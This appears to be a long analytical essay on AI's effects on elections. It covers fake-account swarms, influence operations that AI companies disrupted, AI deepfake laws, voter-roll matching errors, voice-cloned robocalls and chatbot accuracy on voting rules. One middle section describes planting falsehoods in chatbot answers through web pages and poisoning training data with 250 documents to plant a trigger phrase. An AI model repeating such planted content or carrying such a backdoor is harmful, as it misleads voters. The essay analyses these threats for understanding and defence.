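A deepfake shows an event that never happened, and fake accounts can be used to simulate the public reaction to it. Governments were running fake accounts long before LLMs. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency employed people to pose as Americans on Twitter. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that one percent of users saw 70 percent of the agency's content, and that researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The operators had to write or copy the posts themselves, and could rarely find out what worked.

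Schroeder and colleagues use "swarm" for a group of AI agents without these limits. Each agent keeps a stable identity and remembers its past conversations. The group pursues a shared goal but varies its wording and tone, adjusts to people's reactions in real time, works across several platforms, and needs little human supervision. Platforms catch older networks largely by looking for accounts that behave too much alike, such as hundreds that post the same sentence in the same minute, but a swarm can give every account its own slang, interests and active hours. It can also map a social network to find the communities worth joining, and run huge numbers of small trials to learn which message spreads.

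AI-run fake accounts would mainly create false agreement. People judge what is normal or true partly by how many others seem to think so, which is reasonable if those others made up their minds separately. Suppose each stranger online is right 60 percent of the time. If ten independent strangers agree on a claim, they raise even odds to about 58 to 1 in its favor, because each multiplies the odds by 1.5. If a single operator runs all ten accounts, their agreement counts for at most one stranger's opinion, which raises the odds to only 1.5 to 1. A reader who mistakes these accounts for independent people will be far more confident in the claim than he should be.

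Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum for several months in 2024 and 2025, posting more than 1,000 comments. Some accounts claimed to be a trauma counselor or a victim of sexual assault. Forum members learned of the experiment only when the researchers told the moderators, and they were furious. In 2025, scholars at Vanderbilt University analyzed documents from a Chinese company, GoLaxy, that describe a system for profiling individuals and writing posts for realistic fake personas. The documents suggest the company used the system around Taiwan's 2024 election. GoLaxy denied running a bot network.

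Researchers have argued that a self-directed AI swarm could work on an election for months, but no one has observed one doing so. Schroeder and colleagues present the harms of such a swarm as conditional and name forces that might contain them. Users may move to smaller groups or return to established news outlets, and platforms lose money if people leave because the other users aren't real. But if everyone falls back on verified celebrities and big brands, ordinary citizens lose the chance to be heard.

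### Operations that companies have caught

The influence operations that AI companies have exposed look more old-fashioned than a swarm. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, which it described in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. One group, from Iran, invented Western journalists and sent their articles to real publications. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports a total of seven fake journalists and nearly 100 articles, and says the network posted more after war broke out between the United States and Iran in 2026. The Iranian operators also used ChatGPT for mass commenting and to write internal progress reports.

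The main weakness of fake accounts is that few people follow them. Placing an article gets around this because the publication brings its own readers and reputation. The method used to require someone who could write like an American or British freelancer, but an LLM can now do that in many languages. An editor who never meets a contributor has only a fluent email and a plausible biography to go on.

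The Russian group ran a sham think tank, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the center recruited local people who did honest research without knowing who employed them, and that their research made up much of what it published. The operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents. Their main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation, though some of the work seemed intended to affect politics in Argentina and Bolivia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the operation in Category 5 on a six-step scale, the highest rating it has given to an operation it disrupted. Category 5 normally means that prominent people have spread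 the message.

That rating deserves some caution. Much of the evidence about the operation's success comes from reports its operators wrote for their superiors, whom they had reason to impress by exaggerating. On the other hand, the companies can see only what happens on their own services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators combine AI with ordinary websites and accounts and sometimes use several AI models. The operations that companies catch may therefore be the careless ones.

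None of them needed AI to do anything that was impossible before. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that invented Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticized the United States. The accounts also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logging in to several platforms. AI replaces clerical labor here, so a smaller staff can run more personas, but they gain nothing unless someone reads the posts.

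### When the chatbot is the news source

A growing number of people ask a chatbot about the news instead of reading it. In a Pew Research Center survey in August 2025, 9 percent of American adults said they got news from chatbots at least sometimes, and 75 percent said they never did. Use can be higher just before a vote. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues estimated that 13 percent of eligible British voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the week before the 2024 general election. Many more people see AI answers without asking for them. When Pew tracked the browsing of 900 Americans in March 2025, about six in ten saw at least one AI summary in Google's results. People clicked on a search result in 8 percent of visits to results pages with a summary and 15 percent of visits to those without one.

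This can serve free demand or harm it. In Luettgau and colleagues' experiments, people who researched political questions with a chatbot learned as much as people who searched the web. But when 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers about the news in 2025, they found a significant problem in 45 percent, most often with sourcing. A summary also folds several outlets into one voice, so a reader who thinks she has consulted many sources may have consulted only the software that chose among them. (Chatbots that give the wrong polling date are a problem for inclusion, the next link.)

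Someone can plant a falsehood in those answers in two ways. They can publish it widely enough for developers to collect it as training text, and the model may absorb it. Or they can make sure that a chatbot finds their page when it searches the web to answer a user's question. The second method works within hours and doesn't require training a new model. Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, demonstrated it in early 2026 by posting an article on his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim.

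The main suspected case in politics is the Pravda network, a group of around 150 pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024. It tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories spread by the network, and they repeated the falsehood in about a third of their answers. Schroeder and colleagues think the network publishes mainly for machines, a practice called LLM grooming, because its sites are awkward to use, attract few human visitors and carry the same articles on hundreds of domains.

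Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues doubted this and tested it in a 2025 audit. They asked four chatbots 13 questions from different locations and collected 416 answers. Only 5 percent repeated disinformation, and 8 percent mentioned a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on it. The references appeared mostly in reply to narrow questions that reliable outlets had not covered. The researchers attribute this to data voids, where a chatbot uses the only page it finds on a subject. They also criticized NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions in full and for including some designed to provoke a false answer. The wording of a question does affect which sources chatbots cite. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group in London, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in late 2025, the chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources about twice as often for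 questions hostile to Ukraine as for neutral ones.

The data void is the better-supported explanation, but it is only partly reassuring. Planted pages have to compete with plenty of good reporting on large national contests, but there may be none on a race for county judge. Reliable publishers widen the gap when they block AI companies' crawlers, which propagandists have no reason to do. By the end of 2023, about half of the most popular news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawler, according to the Reuters Institute at Oxford. Planting material in a model's training data doesn't require enormous volume either. Anthropic and two British institutes found in 2025 that 250 planted documents could make models of very different sizes respond with gibberish to a trigger phrase. Teaching a model to slander a candidate is harder, and no one has shown it being done to a major chatbot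 during an election.

### "Don't panic yet" and its critics

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay made the best-known argument for calm in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They think propaganda is limited by how much attention people give it, and that making false stories easier to produce changes little because they were never scarce. Most people give their attention to familiar outlets, and the minority who seek out false stories already tend to agree with them. Voters' choices also depend on party loyalty, the economy and many other things that a fake video barely affects. Simon and Altay worry more about politicians who lie in their own names, and about direct attacks on voting and on journalists.

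Their argument accounts well for 2024, which PolitiFact called "not the AI election". Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world that year. Half were not meant to deceive, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. The 2026 midterms were a harder test because spending on AI ads rose more than 3,000-fold, but there is still no good evidence that an AI ad decided any race.

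Critics reply that 2024 was too early to judge. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council argues that campaigns' restraint that year may not last as they gain experience, and in 2026 it did not. Schroeder and colleagues go further. They accept that the Russian accounts of 2016 had no measurable effect on opinions, but attribute this to the limits of human labor. They argue that a swarm of AI accounts would join the conversations people already have and change their sense of what everyone else believes. If that works, the swarm would not face the obstacle Simon and Altay describe, which is getting people's attention for additional articles.

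Nobody has measured how much opinion moves when people spend months among convincing AI-run accounts, and doing so could settle the disagreement. The nearest evidence points toward a small effect. Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot barely changed anyone's mind in eight weeks, though it was only one voice and did not try to look like a majority. Simon and Altay therefore have the stronger case on votes in national elections. Their case is weaker for local races, where voters may have no familiar news outlet to turn to, and for the liar's dividend, which grows with the public's awareness of fakes whether or not any fake persuades.

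### Labels and provenance

A growing number of cameras and AI tools attach provenance data to their files, most often under a standard called C2PA. The device or program adds a record of how it made the file and signs it cryptographically, so that anyone can check whether the file has changed since. The record is easy to lose, because screenshots and many platforms remove it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI video that carried such a record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was artificial, and they had to open the description to see the note. A missing record does not mean that a file is fake, since most genuine files have none.

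Provenance can be more useful for authenticating real footage than for detecting fakes. If a campaign digitally signs all its recordings, reporters can quickly expose an altered one. Signing helps less when a politician dismisses a real recording as fake (the "liar's dividend"), because damaging recordings usually come from someone else's phone and the politician will not vouch for them. Phones that sign what they record would help in those cases.

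California's AI Transparency Act moves in this direction in stages. As amended in 2025, it requires large AI developers, from 2 August 2026, to embed hidden marks in the images, video and audio their systems produce and to offer a free tool for detecting them. Large platforms must show users the provenance data from 2027, and makers of cameras and phones must offer to add it from 2028. The act therefore required the marks during the 2026 midterms but did not yet require platforms to show them. It does not cover text.

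In the European Union, the AI Act's disclosure rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one, with a lighter duty for obvious satire and art. Developers must mark AI output in machine-readable form, though those with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which gives large companies a reason to obey, but the EU cannot enforce the rules against foreign agencies that run their own models.

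Even a label that stays in place has limited effect, as the experiment on deepfake confessions showed. The notice in the Paxton ad technically met the usual requirements of a disclosure rule. Legislators could strengthen such rules by requiring the label to stay on screen throughout the ad, and by requiring ads to identify the invented part, for example by stating that the candidate never said these words.

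### State laws and the courts

No federal law specifically regulates AI in American political ads. Sixteen states had acted by the 2024 election. By October 2026, Solender counts four that ban some uses and 27 more that require disclosure. The Texas ban covers deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election, according to PolitiFact, but Walker wrote about the Paxton ad eight weeks before the vote. An ad released before the 30-day window can spread as widely as one released during it, and a candidate's supporters can keep sharing it after the window opens.

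Courts have been hostile to broader laws. California passed two in 2024, after Elon Musk shared a parody ad in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her own candidacy. One restricted deceptive AI content about candidates for months around an election, and the other required large platforms to block or label it. The parodist sued, and argued that a label of the required size would have filled his whole screen. In August 2025 a federal judge, John Mendez, struck down both laws. He held that the restriction violated the First Amendment, since the government may not punish political speech merely because it is false, and that the duty on platforms conflicted with a federal statute that protects them from liability for what users post.

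Narrow disclosure rules have a better chance of surviving in court, as do ordinary defamation suits, although the suits take years. Public disapproval has not stopped the ads. Greenwood reports that 95 percent of likely voters surveyed by a foundation of political consultants called it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something he never said. Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* cites a report that Democrats planned to restrict AI in ads if they won in November, but any such law would face the same First Amendment objection.

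### Takedowns and public warnings

Takedowns by AI companies have worked against real operations, and they can happen at any time. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement in OpenAI's February report also asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the model refused. But operators come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that had returned after an earlier ban and was using ChatGPT to write video prompts for other companies' models. A ban makes an operation harder to run for a while. It also depends on the company being willing to look, and to publish what it finds when the culprit is a domestic campaign or a government it does business with.

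Platforms could do more, since they can see how accounts behave together. Schroeder and colleagues want them to monitor continuously for improbable coordination, with outside audits, and to let users hide posts that probably come from a swarm. Neither measure requires anyone to judge which opinions are true. But platforms profit from inflated activity, and monitoring could mistake a real protest movement for a swarm, since both produce sudden bursts of similar posts. Requiring proof that each account belongs to a human would be a stronger barrier, but it would have the same drawback as identity checks on public comments unless people could verify themselves and still post anonymously. No large platform has tested such a system during an election.

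Government warnings to the public work quickly when people believe them. In the last weeks of the 2024 campaign, American intelligence agencies and the FBI attributed two fake videos about voting to Russia within days of their release. The Trump administration then closed the FBI's task force on foreign influence and cut back the federal agency that had helped states protect their elections. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that federal cooperation with states and companies had weakened before the midterms. The defense had worked against the fake videos, but it lapsed because it depended on the president's good faith.

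Canada's system for warning voters is harder to shut down. Since 2019 a panel of five senior civil servants has decided whether to alert the public to interference during a campaign, so that no minister has to judge an incident that might help their own party. Security agencies can also publish smaller findings. In April 2025, three weeks before the election, they told voters about a Chinese-linked operation on WeChat that was posting about Prime Minister Mark Carney. The panel has never issued an alert. Critics of its silence in 2019 and 2021 say the threshold is too high, but a low one would give every foreign operator publicity and add to the suspicion that nothing online is real.

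## Who gets to vote

The fourth link, inclusion, requires that all full members of a community have an equal right to take part. Governments can violate it formally by passing a law that bars a group from voting, as Switzerland did to women until 1971. They can also violate it informally by keeping the right in law but making it hard to use, for example by demanding a document that many poor citizens lack or by dropping eligible people from the voter roll.

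AI makes little difference to formal disenfranchisement, because a legislature can write a discriminatory law without help. It could make it cheaper to keep eligible people from voting, and it could also prevent them from voting by accident. The best-documented harm so far comes from software that checks voter rolls, though most of that software compares lists and doesn't use AI. In 2024, robocalls with a cloned voice told thousands of people in New Hampshire not to vote, and chatbots still sometimes give voters the wrong instructions.

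### How software checks a voter roll

Officials have to keep the roll current as people die, move or lose the right to vote. Citizenship is especially hard to check in the United States, which has no complete national list of citizens. Most states ask applicants to swear, under penalty of perjury, that they are citizens. Audits find very few noncitizens on the rolls, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance* (2025).

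A matching program uses a voter's name, date of birth and perhaps part of a Social Security number to look for the same person in another database. If the record there shows a death, a new address or foreign citizenship, the program flags the voter. It can pick the wrong person, because in a country of more than 300 million many people share a name and date of birth. It can also match the right person to an outdated record.

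Kansas ran a program called Interstate Crosscheck for more than two dozen states, and it was prone to the first error. Sharad Goel, Marc Meredith and colleagues estimated that one of its recommended methods for purging duplicates would have removed about 300 registrations used to cast a legitimate vote for each one used to vote twice.

The second error is the main problem with SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) system that agencies once used mostly to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. Officials had to pay for each search and needed the person's immigration number, which voter registration forms don't ask for. In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give states free access to citizenship data. According to ProPublica and The Texas Tribune, DHS added Social Security records so that states could upload whole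 voter rolls, and it tested and released the new version within two weeks.

SAVE first checks the citizenship status recorded by the Social Security Administration. Many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and the record often isn't updated when they naturalize. If it shows a noncitizen, SAVE searches other databases. But the department's naturalization records, which are among the most accurate, often can't be searched without the immigration number. Passport records, which would have cleared some people, were added only after the first states had received their results. The Washington Times (2026) reported that other common errors involve people born abroad to American parents and children who became citizens automatically when a parent did.

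SAVE is a set of linked databases with rules for searching them. It does not use a model that learns from data or makes predictions.

### Why a small error rate flags mostly eligible voters

Suppose a state has 5,000,000 registered voters, of whom 500 are ineligible. Its eligibility check is good by ordinary standards, since it catches 95 percent of the ineligible voters and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the eligible ones.

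| | On the roll | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 500 | 475 | 25 |
| Eligible | 4,999,500 | about 5,000 | about 4,994,500 |

About 91 percent of the people flagged are entitled to vote. The tiny error rate applies to a huge group and the high detection rate to a tiny one, so the mistakes outnumber the catches by more than ten to one. In general, if *N* people are on the roll, *n* of them are ineligible, the check catches a share *c* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the eligible share of the flagged group is:

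$$\frac{f\,(N-n)}{f\,(N-n) + c\,n}$$

For even half of the flags to be correct, the check could wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,500 eligible voters in this state.

Something similar happened in Kansas without any matching software. A law requiring documentary proof of citizenship blocked more than 30,000 people from registering in two years, and the state conceded in court that over 99 percent of them were citizens, according to the Institute for Responsive Government.

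Texas ran more than 18 million voters through SAVE and got 2,724 flags. In September 2026 the state confirmed that at least 578 of those people were citizens (Hutzler, 2026, *The Supreme Court is letting Trump use a faulty database for purges*). The known wrongful flags amount to about 0.003 percent of the roll, some 30 times lower than in the imaginary example, but more than one flag in five was still wrong. The true share may be higher, because a citizen who ignored the letter and had no proof on file would not be among the 578.

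The Bipartisan Policy Center reached a similar figure in December 2026, finding that at least one in five of the people SAVE flagged in four jurisdictions were citizens. *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) quotes the center's conclusion that SAVE "performs poorly" when used alone to determine citizenship, though the center thought it valuable as an initial screen.

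DHS gives a much better number. It told Congress that SAVE was 98 percent accurate in 2025, down from 99 percent the year before. But that figure measures how often employees got the right answer when they checked a case by hand. Before a county clerk removes anyone, she needs to know how many of the names on her list belong to citizens, which the figure doesn't measure.

### What happened to the people flagged

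Wrong flags do harm when officials act on them before checking them. In Missouri, state officials told counties to make flagged voters temporarily unable to vote before anyone had confirmed the results. Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, received a list of 74 names. One of her employees had registered the second person on it at his naturalization ceremony. After DHS corrected its data, her list shrank to 33 names and St. Louis County's fell from 691 to 133. About 70 clerks from both parties wrote to the speaker of the Missouri House, saying there were better ways to find noncitizens.

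Texas sent the names to its counties, which mailed letters asking for proof of citizenship. Under state law, a county cancels the registration of anyone who doesn't answer within 30 days. The state had not first checked the names against the files of its Department of Public Safety, which sees proof of citizenship or legal residence when it issues a driver's license. By December 2025, Travis County, which includes Austin, had learned that 11 of its 97 flagged voters had already proved their citizenship to that department. In May 2026, The Washington Times put the number at 65.

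In August 2026 the state told counties to reinstate people whom the license files had cleared, according to The Texas Tribune. Nobody yet knew how many citizens had lost their registration. Some counties had removed everyone who missed the deadline from the rolls, while others had not.

SAVE also found people who should not have been registered. In Denton County, north of Dallas, 14 of the 84 people flagged had stated on their forms that they weren't citizens, but election workers had registered them anyway. Across seven states with about 35 million registered voters, the searches flagged roughly 4,200 people, or about 0.01 percent, including those flagged by mistake. DHS announced that it had found about 2,500 noncitizen voters in Georgia, but most of them had only applied to register and were never on the roll, according to *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters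 at all* (Groves, 2026).

All this was too small to decide most elections. Five weeks before the 2026 midterms, News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) reported no purges large enough to meaningfully affect the midterms. Still, the 578 citizens in Texas outnumber the 537 votes by which George W. Bush carried Florida in 2000. Most of the 578 seem to have been naturalized citizens, so the errors fell mainly on one group of voters, which conflicts with the equal rights that the norm of inclusion promises.

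The check may also frighten eligible people. DHS refers flagged voters for possible criminal investigation, and had passed on more than 20,000 names by March 2026. Few Texans answered the letters, and The Texas Tribune reported that at least one county official thought arrests of American citizens by immigration agents might be a reason. Error rates don't count people who decide it is safer not to reply or register.

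### Mass challenges in Georgia and India's roll revision

Private citizens can use matching software too. Georgia lets any voter challenge the registrations of any number of others in the same county. After a 2021 law made this explicit, voters filed nearly 100,000 challenges, and ProPublica found that about 89,000 of them came from six activists. EagleAI, a program developed by a retired Georgia doctor, compares the roll with address changes, property records and other public data, and helps the user fill in the challenge forms. Former Trump lawyer Cleta Mitchell's Election Integrity Network has promoted it. Despite its name, the program seems to rely much more on list matching than on AI.

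Van Ham and Lindberg's model of manipulation helps explain the appeal of using software to challenge voters' eligibility. The challenger spends almost nothing directly on each challenge, while the county still has to review every one. Most of the Georgia challenges failed, but only after officials had spent time on them.

The largest software-driven check of voter rolls took place in India. In June 2025 the Election Commission began a "Special Intensive Revision" in the state of Bihar. Voters had to submit new forms, and many also had to produce documents. The draft roll left out about 6.5 million names, and the commission attributed the omissions to deaths, moves and duplicates. The Supreme Court ordered it to publish the omitted names and the reason for each omission.

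When the revision reached West Bengal, software compared voters with the 2002 roll and flagged about 12.5 million people for "logical discrepancies", such as a differently spelled father's name or an improbable age gap between parent and child. The Nobel Prize-winning economist Amartya Sen received a notice because the data showed him as less than 15 years younger than his mother. A clerk could apply these fixed rules by hand, but AI may have been used in an earlier step. Mamata Banerjee, then the state's chief minister and an opponent of the revision, said that officials had used AI to digitize the 2002 roll and that the resulting errors showed up as discrepancies. Her claim is plausible because text-recognition software often misreads old printed lists, but she had a political interest in making it.

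Automated checks have wrongly flagged voters in real elections, but AI's effect on the problem is mostly a matter of argument so far. An LLM could reduce errors by reading naturalization papers and recognizing that two spellings of a name belong to one person. It could also write thousands of differently worded challenges to voters' registrations, each with plausible evidence that a small county office has no time to examine. Either way, the proportion of noncitizens on the rolls would stay the same, so in a state like the one above, even a better check would flag more citizens than noncitizens unless it wrongly flagged fewer than one in 10,000 eligible voters.

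### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of residents got a phone call in a voice that sounded like Joe Biden's. The voice opened with his catchphrase, "What a bunch of malarkey", and told Democrats to save their vote for the general election because "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday". Voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in November. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Estimates of the number of calls ranged from 5,000 to 25,000.

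Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, commissioned the recording. Phillips's campaign denied knowing about it. Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans, told reporters he had made it with commercial voice-cloning software in under half an hour, for $150. Kramer said he wanted to warn the country about AI.

The calls were a real attempt to keep people at home, but nobody has shown that they worked. Biden was not on the ballot, because the national party had not approved the date of the primary, and he won easily through write-in votes. The state attorney general's office announced an investigation the day after the calls, and the story led the national news before the polls opened.

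Regulators acted faster than the criminal courts. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law on phone calls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent. It later fined Kramer $6 million, which he said he would not pay, and Lingo Telecom, the company that carried the calls, settled for $1 million. New Hampshire charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanor counts of impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, and in June 2025 a jury acquitted him on all counts.

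Prosecutors also had trouble with an older kind of deception. In 2016 Douglass Mackey, a Trump supporter, posted images telling Clinton voters they could vote by text message. A jury convicted him in 2023, but a federal appeals court threw out the conviction in 2025 for lack of evidence that he conspired with others.

The closest case since then was in Ireland. In October 2025, days before the presidential election, AI versions of two well-known broadcasters announced in a fake news bulletin that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn and that the vote would not go ahead. Connolly denounced the video, Meta removed it from Facebook within hours, and she won by a wide margin. There appears to be no similarly well-documented case from the 2026 midterms of a cloned voice telling people not to vote.

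A smaller attack might be harder to spot. Aspen Digital, a program of the Aspen Institute, warned in 2024 about "hyperlocal" voter suppression, in which AI runs text campaigns, interactive phone calls and fake local news sites aimed at a single community. A call in an unfamiliar voice, claiming to come from the county clerk and reporting that one polling place has moved, would be less likely to attract reporters than an imitation of a president. It could also answer questions in Spanish or Vietnamese. Such attacks have been predicted but not observed, although small operations like these might go unreported.

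### Chatbots that give the wrong instructions

A chatbot can tell a voter the wrong deadline without anyone intending harm. Voting rules differ between states and sometimes between counties, and they change from one election to the next, while much of a model's training data describes earlier elections.

Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported on a 2024 test in which election officials and other experts rated 130 answers from AI models. A majority of the raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate. One answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message, which no state allows.

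Accuracy has improved a great deal since then. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an audit by Princeton researcher Kevin Greene of how chatbots and Google's AI summaries answered questions about who may vote and when, where and how to do so. Most models were accurate about 92 to 95 percent of the time, though some refused to answer. The models did consistently worse in Spanish than in English or Chinese. *AI and Elections* (2026), by States United, an American group that works to protect elections, recorded error rates of 8.2 percent for ChatGPT and 6.9 percent for Google's AI in autumn 2025. When the group tested them again in early 2026 with questions about three states, it found no factual errors.

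*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, an Institute for Strategic Dialogue study (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni 2026), reported much worse results than Greene, largely because it required answers to be complete. In June 2026 the researchers asked six chatbots, with web search turned on, about voting in ten states. Only 71 percent of the English answers and 55 percent of the Spanish ones were accurate and complete. The researchers marked an answer down if a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or get turned away, for instance because it left out a required step. Outdated or plainly wrong answers made up 12 percent in English and 18 percent in Spanish, which is closer to Greene's figures. The researchers also chose states with recent changes and lawsuits, where models are most likely to make mistakes.

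The models' performance varied widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave an accurate and complete answer 89 percent of the time in English and 82 percent in Spanish, while Meta's Muse Spark did so 61 and 38 percent of the time. Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as 4 November 2026, a day late. Each model answered each question only once, so small differences between models mean little, but all six did worse in Spanish.

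Many people are exposed to these errors, though the harm to each is probably small. In a Pew survey, 8 percent of American adults, or about 21 million people, reported using a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each had asked one question about how to vote, an error rate of 5 to 8 percent would have produced between 1 million and 1.7 million wrong answers. That surely overstates the damage, because many asked about candidates instead, and people often see the right date elsewhere. No study has yet traced a lost vote to a chatbot. But the mistakes aren't spread evenly. In the ten-state test, a Spanish speaker was 50 percent more likely to get an outdated or wrong answer.

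Election officials have little say in what chatbots tell voters. A clerk who moves a polling place at short notice has no dependable way to get the new address into a chatbot's answers. Bode and Groome report that Isabel Linzer, an analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, found a sizable gap in communication between AI companies and election offices. Lia Merivaki, a professor of government who has studied officials' position with Linzer, presented survey data in which officials worried mainly about accuracy and about losing the public's trust.

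### Repairing a removal before election day

Most rules require officials to send a letter before they remove a voter from the rolls. The letter helps only if it arrives, the voter reads it, and the deadline leaves time to find the required documents. When a voter seems to have moved, the National Voter Registration Act of 1993 requires officials to send a notice and then wait through two federal general elections before removing the name, unless the voter confirms the move. Texas, by contrast, gave suspected noncitizens 30 days to respond. PBS's *Critics fear a midterm purge* reported that some states suspend suspected noncitizens immediately.

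A better procedure would make the state do the checking. When Texas finally asked the Department of Public Safety to check its 2,724 names, the department took about six weeks and cleared hundreds of people without those people having to do anything. A law could require this check before the first letter goes out, and let an office cancel a registration only on evidence about the individual. Without such a law, officials who want a long list of noncitizens have no reason to run the check.

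The same 1993 law bars states from systematically removing ineligible voters in the 90 days before a federal election, except for people who have died or asked to leave the roll. The ban gives wrongly removed voters time to notice, and it covers 44 states and Washington, D.C. Votebeat (2024) reported that a judge had made Alabama reinstate voters under it that October. The same month, the Supreme Court let Virginia continue a purge that lower courts had found probably illegal, and gave no reasons. According to Michigan Public's *A federal law bans late voter roll purges* (2026), Republican officials now argue that the ban doesn't protect noncitizens, who were never eligible, and that a database search counts as an individual check. If courts accept the second argument, the ban will have little effect, because software can run any number of such checks in an afternoon.

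For now, the 90-day ban is the strongest American protection against mass removals of voters. The Supreme Court has agreed to decide its future in an Arizona case, *RNC v. Mi Familia Vota*, with a ruling expected in 2027. A federal judge blocked the enlarged SAVE in June 2026 for violating privacy and voting rights, but the Supreme Court has since allowed it to run, as NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reported in September.

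Same-day registration lets a voter whose name is missing from the rolls register at the polling place. It fixes mistakes from any source, including a chatbot that gave the wrong registration deadline, without requiring an official to admit an error. More than half the states don't offer it. It helps less when the dispute is about citizenship, since the voter may have to show a passport or naturalization certificate on the spot.

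Nearly every state without same-day registration offers provisional ballots. A voter whose name is missing from the roll fills one in, and officials decide afterward whether to count it. This preserves the vote of someone whose valid registration a clerk overlooked. It does much less for someone whose registration the state has canceled, because the later check may only confirm that she isn't on the roll.

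### Stopping bad calls and bad answers

The FCC's rule gives phone companies a reason to refuse suspicious traffic, since Lingo paid a large penalty for carrying Kramer's calls. Investigators found him within weeks because he had hired American companies that kept records. A foreign service that routes calls through several countries would be harder to trace, and fines come long after the vote. A quick correction does more good before the polls close. New Hampshire's officials and the Connolly campaign both responded within about a day. Any election office can prepare to do the same by agreeing in advance with local broadcasters and phone companies on whom to call.

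The obvious remedy is for chatbots to send people to the office that runs the election, but developers haven't made them do this reliably. In the 2024 test, none of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 mentioned CanIVote.org, the officials' site where OpenAI had promised to send voters. In early 2026, States United found that ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election site in 39 percent of its answers. Google's AI mentioned it in 56 percent of its written answers, but during the test Google began replacing many of them with bare lists of links, none of which recommended the official site.

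When asked where to find the nearest polling place, though, ChatGPT gave the referral 88 percent of the time. It can't answer that question without the voter's address. Companies could make their chatbots give the same referral for questions about registration deadlines and mail ballots before the next election, and outsiders can measure whether they have. Election offices can help by keeping their pages current, translating them into Spanish and letting AI companies' crawlers read them. Companies would still be giving these referrals voluntarily, so voters are safer checking any date a chatbot gives them with the county.

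## Ballot secrecy and pressure on voters

Registered voters may still be afraid to vote as they like. The fifth link, insulation, protects them from that pressure. Intimidation and vote buying are the two ways to violate it, and both work much better if someone can find out how a person voted. AI can help people trace ballots through flawed election records, as a researcher did in Georgia in 2026. It can also guess a person's politics from ordinary online posts. Both methods have worked in tests, but there appears to be no documented case of anyone using either to buy or compel a vote.

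### Why secrecy defeats bribes and threats

Suppose a man offers a voter $50 to support his candidate. He can hold her to the bargain only if he can see her ballot. If it is secret, she can take the money and vote as she pleases, so he has little reason to make the offer. Threats fail for the same reason, since an employer who wants to fire everyone who voted for the opposition can't tell who they are. The ballot has to stay secret even from people the voter would like to show it to, because if she could prove how she voted, someone could demand the proof.

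Secrecy can also fail by degrees. Let *b* be the bribe, *c* the smallest sum for which she would vote against her own preference, and *a* the chance that the buyer judges her vote correctly. If he pays whenever he thinks she complied, she collects with probability *a* if she did and 1 − *a* if she didn't. Selling her vote is worthwhile only if

$$b\,(2a - 1) > c$$

When the ballot is perfectly secret, the buyer can only guess at random how someone voted, so *a* is one half and no bribe is large enough. If he is always right, any bribe above *c* is enough. If he is right 80 percent of the time, he has to offer about 1.67 times *c*, which is expensive but possible.

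In Chile, landowners controlled the votes of the workers who lived on their estates until the country introduced an effective secret ballot in 1958. The economists Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson found that right-wing parties had done much better in places with many such workers, and that this advantage disappeared after the reform.

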